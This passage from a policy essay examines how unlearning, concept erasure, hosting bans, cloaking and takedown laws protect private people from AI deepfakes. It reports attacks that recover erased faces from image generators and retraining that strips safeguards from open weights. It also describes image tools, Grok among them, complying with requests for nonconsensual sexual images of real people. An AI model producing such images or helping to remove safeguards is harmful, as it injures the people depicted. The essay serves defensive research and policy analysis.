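Here e_t is the error on the forgotten material after *t* relearning steps, and e* is the error of a model fully trained on it. Suppose two models both start with an error of 0.9, and e* is 0. The first has errors of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so its delay is 1.3. The second has errors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so its delay is 2.7. The two would score the same on direct questions before relearning, but the first had probably kept more of the material. Tran and Woo tested the measure on image classifiers and image generators, not on facts about people.

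*BLADE* (2026) describes a method that was tested on removing two of the author profiles in TOFU. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, against 0.64 for NPO. But both BLADE and its closest rival got worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten biographies. This relearning test uses all of the forgotten text, so even a model that had never seen it would learn something.

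*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a fairer test. After a tenth of the data was removed, the model was fine-tuned on a tenth of the removed data and compared with a model that had never seen any of it. A version built on NPO stayed close to the comparison model throughout. If the result holds for much larger models, relearning would be a weaker objection to unlearning than it was in 2024.

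### Erased celebrities in image generators

Tests on image generators mostly use celebrities, because a model must have learned a face before anyone can erase it, which rules out people like the nurse. Erasing one face easily changes the model's pictures of other people, since faces share much of their structure. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), an earlier method that erased Bruce Lee also shifted the pictures of Tom Cruise by 13.11 on a standard measure of change in a set of images. The paper's own method reduced the shift to 5.89.

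Erasure scores can mislead because, as *TEA* (2026) points out, a picture without a face counts as a success, so a method can score well by failing to draw a person at all. *TEA*'s own method removed up to ten celebrities at once and still produced a face in at least 96.8 percent of the pictures. In 2025, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* tested removing up to 50 celebrities at once, which was too many for one of the older methods in its comparison.

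Erased faces can also be recovered. *TINA+* (2026) tested Gandikota and colleagues' method and a more robust one, STEREO, on three celebrities. Against the older method, attacks that only changed the prompt succeeded at most 12 percent of the time, but attacks that used the weights worked well. STEREO resisted attacks through text, but a search that started from a photo of the celebrity recovered a recognisable face from models treated with either method. The photo may have supplied some of the likeness, so this is weaker evidence that the models retained the face than recovering it from a name would be.

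Two months later, *VisualErase* (2026) reported a defence that also held against TINA+. No attack on an erased celebrity, Taylor Swift, succeeded more than 8 percent of the time, as measured by recognition software. The paper attributes the few successes in three of the attacks to recognition errors, since none of those pictures looked like her. Defences are ahead for now, although STEREO also looked strong until somebody tried a different kind of attack.

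### Requests that nobody has tested

No public benchmark tests what happens when a real private person asks to be removed from a deployed frontier model. Hu and colleagues explain that privacy law largely prevents researchers from publishing real private data to test on, so the people in these tests are invented. Outsiders also can't apply unlearning to a model whose weights they don't have.

Sun and colleagues trained their models on about 167 questions and answers about each invented person, then gave each unlearning method the complete list. In the nurse's case, Mill Road might appear in a single forum post that the developer can't find. The model would have learned the fact less thoroughly, which should make it easier to remove, but the developer would have less data to give the unlearning method. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

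Some researchers have begun to test unlearning with requests that arrive over time. *FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that repeating a method for each new request often ruins the model quickly, and considers whether someone might file masses of requests to cause that damage. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that a developer would collect requests and process them in rounds. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes nine rounds that removed up to 90 percent of TOFU's authors, or 180 people, with a better balance between forgetting and general ability than the rival methods. A popular chatbot could receive thousands of requests in a year, far more than this test covered.

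### Whether partial forgetting is worth having

A defender of unlearning can reply that removal doesn't have to be perfect. The landlord will type one question and read the answer, not fine-tune the model or examine its internal scores. Direct questions mostly failed in Hu and colleagues' postcode test. Suppose 40 people a year ask a chatbot where the nurse lives. If it gives her street half the time, about 20 learn it. If unlearning cuts the chance to 2 percent, the expected number falls below one.

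This is a good argument for removing a true detail from a hosted model, but a filter on her name would also stop the landlord and would cost much less. Unlearning, unlike a filter, applies to every product built on the model. It should also work better on unexpected wordings, but IDUnlearn-Bench casts doubt on that, since a model that fails to answer a question may still answer it in reverse.

The defence also needs a large reduction in how often the model gives the right street. MMUnlearner cut that rate from 99 to 45 percent on Qwen3-VL-4B, so the model would still give the right street for 18 of the 40 people. It would also fail the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity. A hosted model that leaks nothing in ordinary use might pass, even if an auditor with full access to its weights could find traces of a person's address, because hardly anybody has such access.

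## What survives once the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has full access to the model, which outsiders don't have with a hosted chatbot, and protections that worked for the chatbot may fail.

### The remedies on a stranger's computer

Blocklists and likeness filters are separate programs from the model, so the stranger in case C, running it at home, can leave them off. A developer can release a filter with the weights, but anyone who modifies the model and passes it on can leave the filter out.

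Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that hosting sites restrict, mostly sexual content. Of the 1,141 that were complete models rather than add-ons, only 45 still included the most widely available safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off. Makers of such models are the least likely to keep a filter, so ordinary users may well keep it more often, but the nurse needs protection from the people who don't keep it.

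Limits on repeated attempts disappear as well, because the stranger has no account for anyone to suspend.

Unlearning seems to fare better, since it changes the weights themselves. But further training can bring the unlearned material back, and the stranger is already training the model further on the nurse's face. In case C there is also nothing to unlearn, because the stranger supplies the photos.

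Takedown still works on pictures the stranger posts, and a model-sharing site can delete the add-on if the stranger uploads it there, but files that stay on the stranger's disk are out of reach.

Companies also run published weights on their own servers. If the landlord in case A uses a tenant-screening firm that does this, only that firm can block the nurse's name, and she would first have to find out which firm it is. Companies host published image models too. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 offerings from two companies to the models in their collection. Customers could use those models without a powerful computer of their own.

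### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Somebody has already published add-ons for many famous people, so a stranger doesn't have to train one. Hawkins and colleagues made the fullest count of these add-ons, in two parts.

One study found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They had been downloaded 14,908,183 times, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRAs. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024.

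For the second part, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds, for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. (Flux is a newer family of open-weights image generators.) After dropping those with very few downloads, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Women were also the subjects of 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models.

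The figures have several limits. The first count depends on uploaders tagging their models honestly. One person can download a model many times, and a single download can produce any number of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how many of the models make convincing or sexual pictures. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy".

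There is little evidence about private people. The finding that targets include people with fewer than 10,000 followers rests on one Instagram user. More than a thousand "Celebrity" models had a tag for Instagram, but people can be famous on Instagram, so the tag doesn't show that they are private. Public sites are also a poor place to look for models of somebody like the nurse. A model of a film star attracts thousands of downloads, but a man who has made a model of a colleague has little reason to upload it, since the site's other users don't know who she is.

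Paid requests show some of this hidden demand. In late 2023 Civitai began letting users offer rewards for models or pictures they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a private person with no significant presence online. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests made up to January 2025 and found 323 for real people, mostly actresses. In four cases the target was supposedly the requester or the requester's spouse. One of these requesters mentioned a wife only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no way to check these claims, and the women in the pictures could object only if they happened to see the page.

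### Civitai's ban and the copies

When Hawkins and colleagues did their count, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so uploaders broke no rule if their sample pictures weren't suggestive. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter and prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, but the site still hosted almost 200 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues identified.

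In August 2024 Civitai banned paid requests for real people, though Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. On May 22, 2025 it extended the ban to every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. *Policy Update* (2025), its announcement, expressly included private individuals. Civitai said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also cited new legislation.

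In principle, this rule is what the nurse would want from a hosting site, because it protects her without her having to ask. But it is hard to enforce for her, because a moderator can recognise a film star by name or face, while an add-on called "Anna" with pictures of an unknown woman could just as well depict an invented character.

Users had warning of the ban, so they organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The models were still there more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some remained available for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

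Other copies went to archive sites that exist partly to preserve what Civitai deletes. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 of the models they studied listed on one such site, and 997 (12 percent) had already disappeared from Civitai. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links to sexual models posted on the anonymous message board 4chan. Nearly all led to a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63 percent of the linked models there at least once. The two percentages differ partly because 4chan users have most reason to link to an archive when the original has gone.

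Later counts of models of real people are much lower than the first, but they don't show that the ban worked, because each measured something different.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Models of real people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawkins and colleagues, first part | Civitai, to December 2024 | Everything with the tag "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, second part | Civitai and Hugging Face, to December 2024 | Stable Diffusion and Flux models in regular use | About 2,080 |
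| 404 Media | Hugging Face, 2025 | Models re-uploaded after Civitai's ban | Over 5,000 |
| Cui and colleagues | Links on one 4chan board, early 2026 | Sexual add-ons for one particular person | 864 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight sites, to May 2026 | Models that openly advertised a restricted use | 935 |

Wang and colleagues searched for words, such as "nudify", taken from the sites' rules, so they would have missed an add-on titled with only a woman's name. They call their total a lower bound.

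### Whether limits on hosting reduce the harm

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that 4chan users shared more models and add-ons in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests that the ban may have pushed some of this activity to 4chan.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the closure of MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for fake pornography. It shut down in May 2025 when a service provider dropped it, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. They used posts about other kinds of pornography on three surviving sites to estimate how much fake pornography those sites would otherwise have received. All three received more than estimated, and the increase lasted.

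They conclude that the two events moved the activity rather than suppressing it. The data are better evidence that activity moved than that it wasn't suppressed. If a closed site had 1,000 posts a week and the surviving sites gained 400, the total would still have fallen by 600. Data from three sites can't establish the total, and on one of them the increase began before the closure.

Kamachee and colleagues make the best case for using safeguards anyway. They reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless while unsafe models remain available. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the works. Many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the first search fails. This argument is convincing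 for someone like the colleague in case B, but the stranger in case C is more like the determined pirate and has already downloaded what they need.

Hosting is also more concentrated than you would expect from the number of sites. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's copies on Hugging Face to 424 accounts, which had uploaded 3,820 files. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of the archive's stock. Wang and colleagues also want sites to share hashes of the models they ban, so that a file deleted from one site can't reappear on another. This would work much like StopNCII's list for pictures, and would similarly miss a new add-on for the same person.

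Hugging Face's enforcement has so far lagged behind its own rules. Its content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), states that "we hold consent as a core value". In July 2026, the European research group AI Forensics reported that the site hosted models built specifically to undress a person in a photo, as well as "Spaces", tools that run in a web browser, that did the same. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, AI Forensics gave nine leading image-editing tools an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked them to make her topless. Seven complied. The group then set up a tool that recorded requests but produced no images. Within a week it received 1,081 submissions, 73 percent of them sexual, though nothing marked the tool as intended for adult content.

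These findings led to a letter to Hugging Face, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on its website. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) also mentions regulatory scrutiny in the European Union and Britain. Spaces should be easier to control than downloadable models because Hugging Face hosts them. It could refuse requests there, as OpenAI and Google did in the Reuters test of January 2026, even when the underlying weights are public.

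### One photo instead of an add-on

The ban on models of real people may matter less to the nurse than it seems to. Cui and colleagues collected posts from a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual fakes. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 fake images and videos, and 55.8 percent showed people who were not celebrities. The figure was around 5 percent in earlier studies, which mostly covered places where the people making the fakes choose whom to depict.

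The software that sorted famous people from others was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the exact share of each is uncertain. Cui and colleagues also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity. Even so, the pictures differed sharply from the add-ons on the same board, where 98.6 percent of the sexual add-ons for particular people depicted famous women. Private people appeared in the pictures but hardly ever had a published model of their own.

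People who make sexual deepfakes no longer need an add-on trained on their target. Cui and colleagues explain that current open-weights tools can undress somebody in a single photo or turn the photo into a short sexual video. The 20 images that Hawkins and colleagues reported were needed to train an add-on. The stranger would now need only the nurse's staff portrait, so a site could perfectly enforce a ban on models of real people without protecting her.

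The remaining ingredient is the general ability to draw realistic naked bodies, and a developer can do something about that before releasing the weights.

### Leaving nudity out of the training data

Developers can filter sexual images out of the training data, and a model trained without pornography should be bad at generating it. The three main generations of Stable Diffusion are close to a natural experiment in this kind of filtering. Stability AI, their developer, barely filtered the data for the first generation and removed adult content for the second. It has not disclosed what it did for the third, Stable Diffusion XL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that Civitai users had built on each generation.

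| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Sexual models built on it | Sexual models per 100 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Yes | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

Much of the fall in sexual models from 37,075 to 186 reflects the second generation's general unpopularity. The ratios imply that users built about 76,000 non-sexual models on the first generation and only about 930 on the second. That is roughly an 80-fold drop, compared with a 200-fold drop for sexual models. The share of models that are sexual is a fairer measure, and it fell from about a third to a sixth.

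The second generation was unpopular partly because of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who disliked it because it was bad at depicting nudity and celebrities and at imitating artists' styles. Those users could keep using the first generation, whose weights they already had. A developer that filters its data may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law or public pressure binds both. Arkansas took a step toward such a law in April 2025 with an act that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked reasonable safeguards.

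Filtering can also be too weak. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data of Wan, its open-weights video generator, but Cui and colleagues attributed two thirds of the videos in their collection to Wan. Kamachee and colleagues could not judge what had gone wrong because Alibaba published no details and did not answer their questions. They asked the developers of all ten popular open-weights video generators about safeguards and received one short reply.

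Even after thorough filtering, enough further training on sexual images will teach a model to produce them, and one person who does this can share the result with everybody else. Filtering makes the first sexual version harder to build, and hosting limits make copies harder to get, so the two measures work best together. Neither has much effect on older weights. In May 2026 the sites that Wang and colleagues searched still offered 4,812 models built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion.

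### Safeguards that resist further training

Developers can also try to make the model hard to retrain. A common approach rehearses the attack while the safeguard is being built:

1. Copy the model and train the copy for *k* steps on the forbidden material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now produces that material.
3. Adjust the original model so that the next copy will do worse, while keeping its ordinary abilities.
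4. Repeat many times.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λL_forbidden(θ_k)

where L_keep is the model's error on ordinary pictures, L_forbidden its error on forbidden ones, θ_k the weights after *k* steps of the rehearsed attack, and λ the importance of resisting it. Plain unlearning tries to make the forbidden error high at step 0. This method tries to keep it high at step *k*.

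Kamachee and colleagues describe most current unlearning methods as brittle but see progress on methods that resist retraining. Their best example is a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues, which withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images. The protected model could still learn from harmless pictures, which matters because people choose open weights largely to adapt them.

The 2,500-step limit measures how much effort an attack takes, and an attacker with a good graphics card can run many more steps in a weekend. The simulated attacks also cover only the kinds that the developer thought of. Hosted services can improve a filter after somebody gets around it, but a published safeguard has to withstand every later technique unchanged. Kamachee and colleagues therefore want developers to test their models against harmful retraining before release, and to open access in stages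 so that they can watch for misuse while they still control the weights. None of the ten video developers reported doing either.

The 2,500 steps may be enough to deter a casual user. The EU holds whoever removes a model's safeguards liable for the new version, which could also discourage businesses from removing them for casual users.

### Cloaking the photos

The nurse could try to protect her photos instead of changing the models. Cloaking software changes a picture so slightly that people notice little or nothing, but a model learns the wrong thing from it. PhotoGuard, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was meant to disrupt edits like the one in case B. Anti-DreamBooth, published in 2023, was meant to disrupt the training of a personal model, as in case C.

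The software treats the photo as a list of brightness values **x** and looks for a small change **d** that makes a model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(**x** + **d**), with no value changing by more than *ε*

*ε* might be 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a point with a brightness of 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A larger *ε* protects better but leaves visible smudges, which people dislike in a portrait.

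Cloaking is the only one of these measures that the nurse could use without asking a company for anything, but it doesn't hold up well. In 2025 Robert Hönig, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues tested several popular cloaking tools, including Anti-DreamBooth, and found that people with little expertise could defeat all of them. Their test concerned artists' styles rather than faces, but it covered the same kind of protection. That year, researchers in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio also presented LightShed, which recognised almost every image treated with Nightshade, a well-known tool for artists, and could undo the treatment.

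Better cloaks may follow, but timing favours the attacker. The nurse has to choose her cloak when she posts the photo, and she can't replace it on a copy that somebody else has saved. The stranger can save the picture and wait for a model or technique that the cloak's designers had never seen.

She doesn't control most of her photos either. Suppose there are 40 pictures of her online and she cloaks the 10 on her own accounts. The other 30, posted by the hospital, the running club and her friends, are more than enough to train an add-on. To block the newer tools that need only one photo, she would have to persuade all of them to cloak every picture and replace those already online. A hospital could cloak its entire staff page, which might deter a lazy colleague, but restricting the page to staff and patients would probably achieve more.

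### Why a later request can't reach the copies

Suppose a developer publishes an image model in March and 10,000 people download it. In July the nurse asks to be removed. The developer agrees, finds a removal method that works perfectly and publishes a new version in August. The 10,000 copies from March don't change. Their owners have no need to download the August version, and the developer can't replace the files on their computers.

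The law offers little help. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone it has passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Developers seldom know who has their weights, and anyone who has them can pass them on. A licence could require users to delete old versions, but Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable once the weights are public.

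The August version could even do harm, because anyone with both versions could ask each about the same person and compare the answers. If only the first version gives information about that person, they have probably asked to be removed. The developer can reduce this risk by handling many requests together or by waiting for an entirely new model, but then each person has to wait longer.

A safeguard that covers everybody avoids these problems if the developer builds it in before release. For example, if a model is bad at drawing naked people when it is released, every copy starts out with that limitation.

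This works for nudity, which most users can do without. But preventing the stranger from making a clothed picture of the nurse stealing medicines would require a model that can't learn new faces, and people rely on that ability to make pictures of themselves or their children. The model can't distinguish a photo that the nurse supplied from one that the stranger copied.

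## Whether platforms remove what is reported

Blocks and unlearning cannot reach a model on a stranger's computer, but a platform can delete the pictures the stranger posts. It may not do so when the nurse asks. The clearest test of whether platforms remove reported images took place on X in 2024, more than a year and a half before American law set a 48-hour deadline for removal.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

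In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude images of five women who do not exist, so that they could study takedowns without using real victims' pictures. They checked the faces with recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure they did not resemble real people. They then opened ten X accounts, and each account posted all five pictures with hashtags such as "#porn", for a total of 50 posts.

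More than a week later, the researchers began to report the posts, posing as the women shown. For five of the accounts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that the woman in the photo had not consented to the post. For the other five, they used X's copyright form and claimed to own the photo. They watched the posts for 21 days.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
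| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 0 | 25 |
| Average time to removal | Never removed | 20.3 hours |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

The fastest copyright removal took about 13 hours and the slowest just under 25. X did not respond to any of the nudity reports, although its policy required it to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted such images.

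X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 copyright removals were probably closer to five decisions. Even with five decisions on each side, a split this clean would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The posts averaged eight views, so X may have considered them less urgent than a picture that was spreading. The nudity form also asks for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. If X ignored the reports for that reason, it might treat a real victim better. But it could have asked for the missing document, as it asked for more information when Li and colleagues tested a short copyright notice.

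In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, a University of Michigan news article (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice loses its legal protection, and the copyright owner can sue it. In 2024, platforms faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a nudity report. Legal pressure is a plausible explanation, but X also allows consensual adult content, so its moderators had to work out whether the woman had agreed, while a copyright claim needs only a formal statement of ownership.

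The Take It Down Act helps with both problems because it exposes platforms to penalties and accepts a signed statement from the victim. However, it probably puts less pressure on platforms than copyright law does. A film studio can sue a platform itself, whereas the nurse has to hope the FTC acts on her complaint.

Copyright is also a poor tool for her. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so she would own a selfie but probably not her staff portrait. X forwards the complaint, including the complainant's full name and street address, to the person who posted the picture, so in case C she would be sending her home address to the stranger. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by the same team, argues that copyright notices are ineffective against intimate images.

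### After the deadline

For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, the news site Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and websites three times between May 12 and May 19, 2026, the day the requirement took effect. It found some way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and appeared to accept reports only from people with an account. Snapchat's app had no option for deepfakes. Victims who search the web for a form may first see advertisements for paid removal services, some of which don't specialise in fakes.

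Indicator tested whether the forms existed but didn't report any pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the X audit since the deadline, and the FTC does not seem to have published complaint totals or announced a penalty. It is still unclear, then, how often platforms remove a reported picture within 48 hours. A new audit would be easy to design because X's app now has an option labelled "Report content under the US Take It Down Act". Researchers could send some reports that way and others through the older nudity form.

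Most accounts from victims date from before the deadline. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) summarises an interview study, also led by Li, which found that platforms' reporting processes were often "opaque, hostile, and ineffective". The Act should improve these processes, but Li notes that victims must still search for the pictures, document them, report them, check the results and start again when a picture reappears on another site.

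There is also little evidence on wrongful removals. Uploaders have no right of appeal under the Act, so mistakes may leave hardly any public record. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she worries most about people using the Act against trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes.

The X audit somewhat supports this worry. X removed 25 pictures because invented people with randomly generated addresses claimed to own them. American copyright law generally doesn't protect pictures made entirely by a program, so the claims would have been doubtful even under real names. Someone who wanted a rival's lawful photos removed could presumably have done the same. The audit suggests that legal pressure makes a platform remove pictures quickly, but it gives no evidence that the pressure makes the platform check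 claims carefully.

Pfefferkorn also expects politics to affect enforcement, and thinks platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face few consequences whatever they do. If she is right, the Act will be weakest against X, which ignored all 25 nudity reports.

### What stayed up on X

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public account after X restricted it in January 2026. Between February 19 and March 27, they used ten accounts to visit the public page of Grok's replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them. An AI model first counted 2,643 sexualised pictures of real people made without their consent, and human checks reduced the count to about 1,500. That is 3 percent of the image conversations that the model could analyse, or about 40 a day in the sample.

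The 3 percent is far below the 65 percent that the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed as sexualised in early January. The centre used a broader definition, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. Still, the difference is so large that the restrictions probably reduced the abuse. Only 5 percent of the remaining cases were requests to put someone in swimwear. More often, users asked for more revealing clothes (60 percent), a sexualised outfit (54 percent), or less clothing or more nudity (42 percent). Many requests fell into several categories.

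Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets, slightly fewer than celebrities, so the nurse is not an unusual target, even on a public account where everyone can see the request.

The study also gives a rough idea of how many abusive pictures had disappeared. About 1,500 were still available when the researchers' software fetched them. The model could not load the images from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If each of those conversations had contained an abusive picture, nearly half of the abusive pictures would have gone. The true share is probably much smaller, since people delete posts for many reasons.

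Many of these pictures would fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers only exposed intimate parts and sexual acts. A woman whom Grok had depicted in a latex costume would have to rely on X's own rules, and in 2024 reports under those rules led to no removals.

Grok's own website is harder still to monitor. xAI removed the links that *Wired* found there in June 2026, but the nurse would have no reason to check that site for images of herself, and no magazine would be checking on her behalf. The Act's removal duty may not apply to the site, because it mainly offers a chatbot rather than a forum for users' material.

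### StopNCII's four million images

StopNCII, which shares hashes of intimate images with participating companies, has grown quickly. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* marked the service's third anniversary in 2024. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported twice as many images, from more than 785,000 cases. On November 25, 2026, SWGfL announced a total of 4 million, so people added about 2 million images in the past year, compared with 1 million the year before. Bluesky was among the companies that joined in 2025.

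These totals count the hashes people have created, so they measure demand for the service, not how many uploads platforms stopped. They may have risen because more people know about StopNCII, because more people need it, or because fakes have added more pictures to each case, and every picture needs its own hash.

A better measure would be how often participating companies found a match and acted on it. Hickman reports in *Microsoft partners with StopNCII to tackle intimate imagery abuse* that Microsoft began testing the hash list on its search engine, Bing, in March 2024 and had acted on more than 268,000 images by the time it announced the partnership. The list evidently finds a lot of material, but one hash can match many copies, so the figure doesn't show how many people the list helped. And Bing could find those images only because they were already online. Evidence that the list prevents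 sharing would have to come from social networks' records of blocked uploads.

To use StopNCII, the nurse needs a copy of the picture, so a glimpse of it on a colleague's phone isn't enough. But the service accepts semi-nude pictures, according to its home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, so she could probably register a fake that shows her in underwear, which the Act doesn't cover.

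SWGfL also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, whose staff report pictures on behalf of victims in Britain. The home page gives a removal rate of over 90 percent. This is much better than the X audit's result, perhaps because the staff know which forms and contacts work. SWGfL says the helpline has removed more than 450,000 images in 85,000 cases since 2015. At a rate of 90 percent, that would leave about 50,000 images reported but not removed. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* describes the distress of victims who don't know whether people are still viewing or downloading such images. When the helpline can't remove an image, it tries to make it less visible. In October 2026 SWGfL announced that it had gained "trusted flagger" status, which it expects to give the helpline more authority with platforms.

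### Forty-eight hours in case B

Suppose the colleague posts the fake picture of the nurse in a hospital group chat and on a public page where staff share news. The Act's 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request, so they don't include the time it takes her to learn about the picture.

Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags fade after 17. As a simple model, assume that half of the people who will ever see the post have seen it after 12 hours, half of the rest after another 12, and so on. The share who have not yet seen it after *t* hours is

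2^(−*t*/12)

Removing the post at that moment would keep this same share of the audience from seeing it. The table shows the share for a nurse who reports the post at noon on Monday and for one who finds out a day later and reports it at 6 p.m. on Tuesday.

| When she reports | Removed after 1 hour | Removed after 20 hours | Removed after 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours after posting | 79% | 26% | 5% |
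| 33 hours after posting | 14% | 5% | 1% |

X needed about twenty hours to act on a copyright notice. A platform that took the full 48 hours would meet the deadline but prevent almost none of the spread, even if the nurse reported the picture the same day. The 12-hour figure is only an assumption, and removal would prevent more if the picture spread slowly. Removal also keeps the picture from a future employer or patient who searches for her name, a benefit the table leaves out.

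Removing one copy of a picture may leave others online. In a trial before their main study, Li and colleagues reported one of two identical pictures on X, and the other stayed up even when the same account had posted both. Under the Act, X should now look for the second picture too, but an altered copy may still need its own report. If ten copies are online and each independently has the helpline's 90 percent chance of removal, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The nurse would probably be left with at least one, and she would have had to find all ten herself or get help.

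The picture in the group chat is harder to get removed. SWGfL found that nearly one in five of the helpline's cases involved private channels such as messaging apps. In Ireland, the national hotline confirmed the sharing of intimate images in 459 cases in 2025, but only three involved encrypted or private channels, according to the public broadcaster RTÉ. Both figures probably understate private sharing, because people report what they can find and link to. Indicator adds that many fakes circulate in private groups in disappearing messages, which victims can't access. The nurse would need someone in the chat to save the picture and report it for her.

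She could also go to the police, who may be able to identify the sender. In SWGfL's figures, only 4 percent of victims reported their case to the police, and 76 percent of those who did described negative experiences.

Some websites will ignore her. An anonymous operator outside the United States has little to fear from the FTC, and a site that exists to publish such pictures has no reputation to protect. She can still ask search engines to hide the page. Indicator found that Google's removal form has an option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act or an intimate state. The picture would stay on the site, but people who search for her name would be less likely to find it.

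Authorities can also pressure the companies that host the sites. RTÉ reports that the Irish hotline traced 11,779 instances of child abuse material to servers in the Netherlands in 2024 and 1,289 in 2025, after what it called "concerted enforcement activity" there. Some of that material may have moved to servers in other countries. Child abuse material is also illegal almost everywhere, and a hosting company has less reason to act on a fake nude of an adult if its country has no law against such images.
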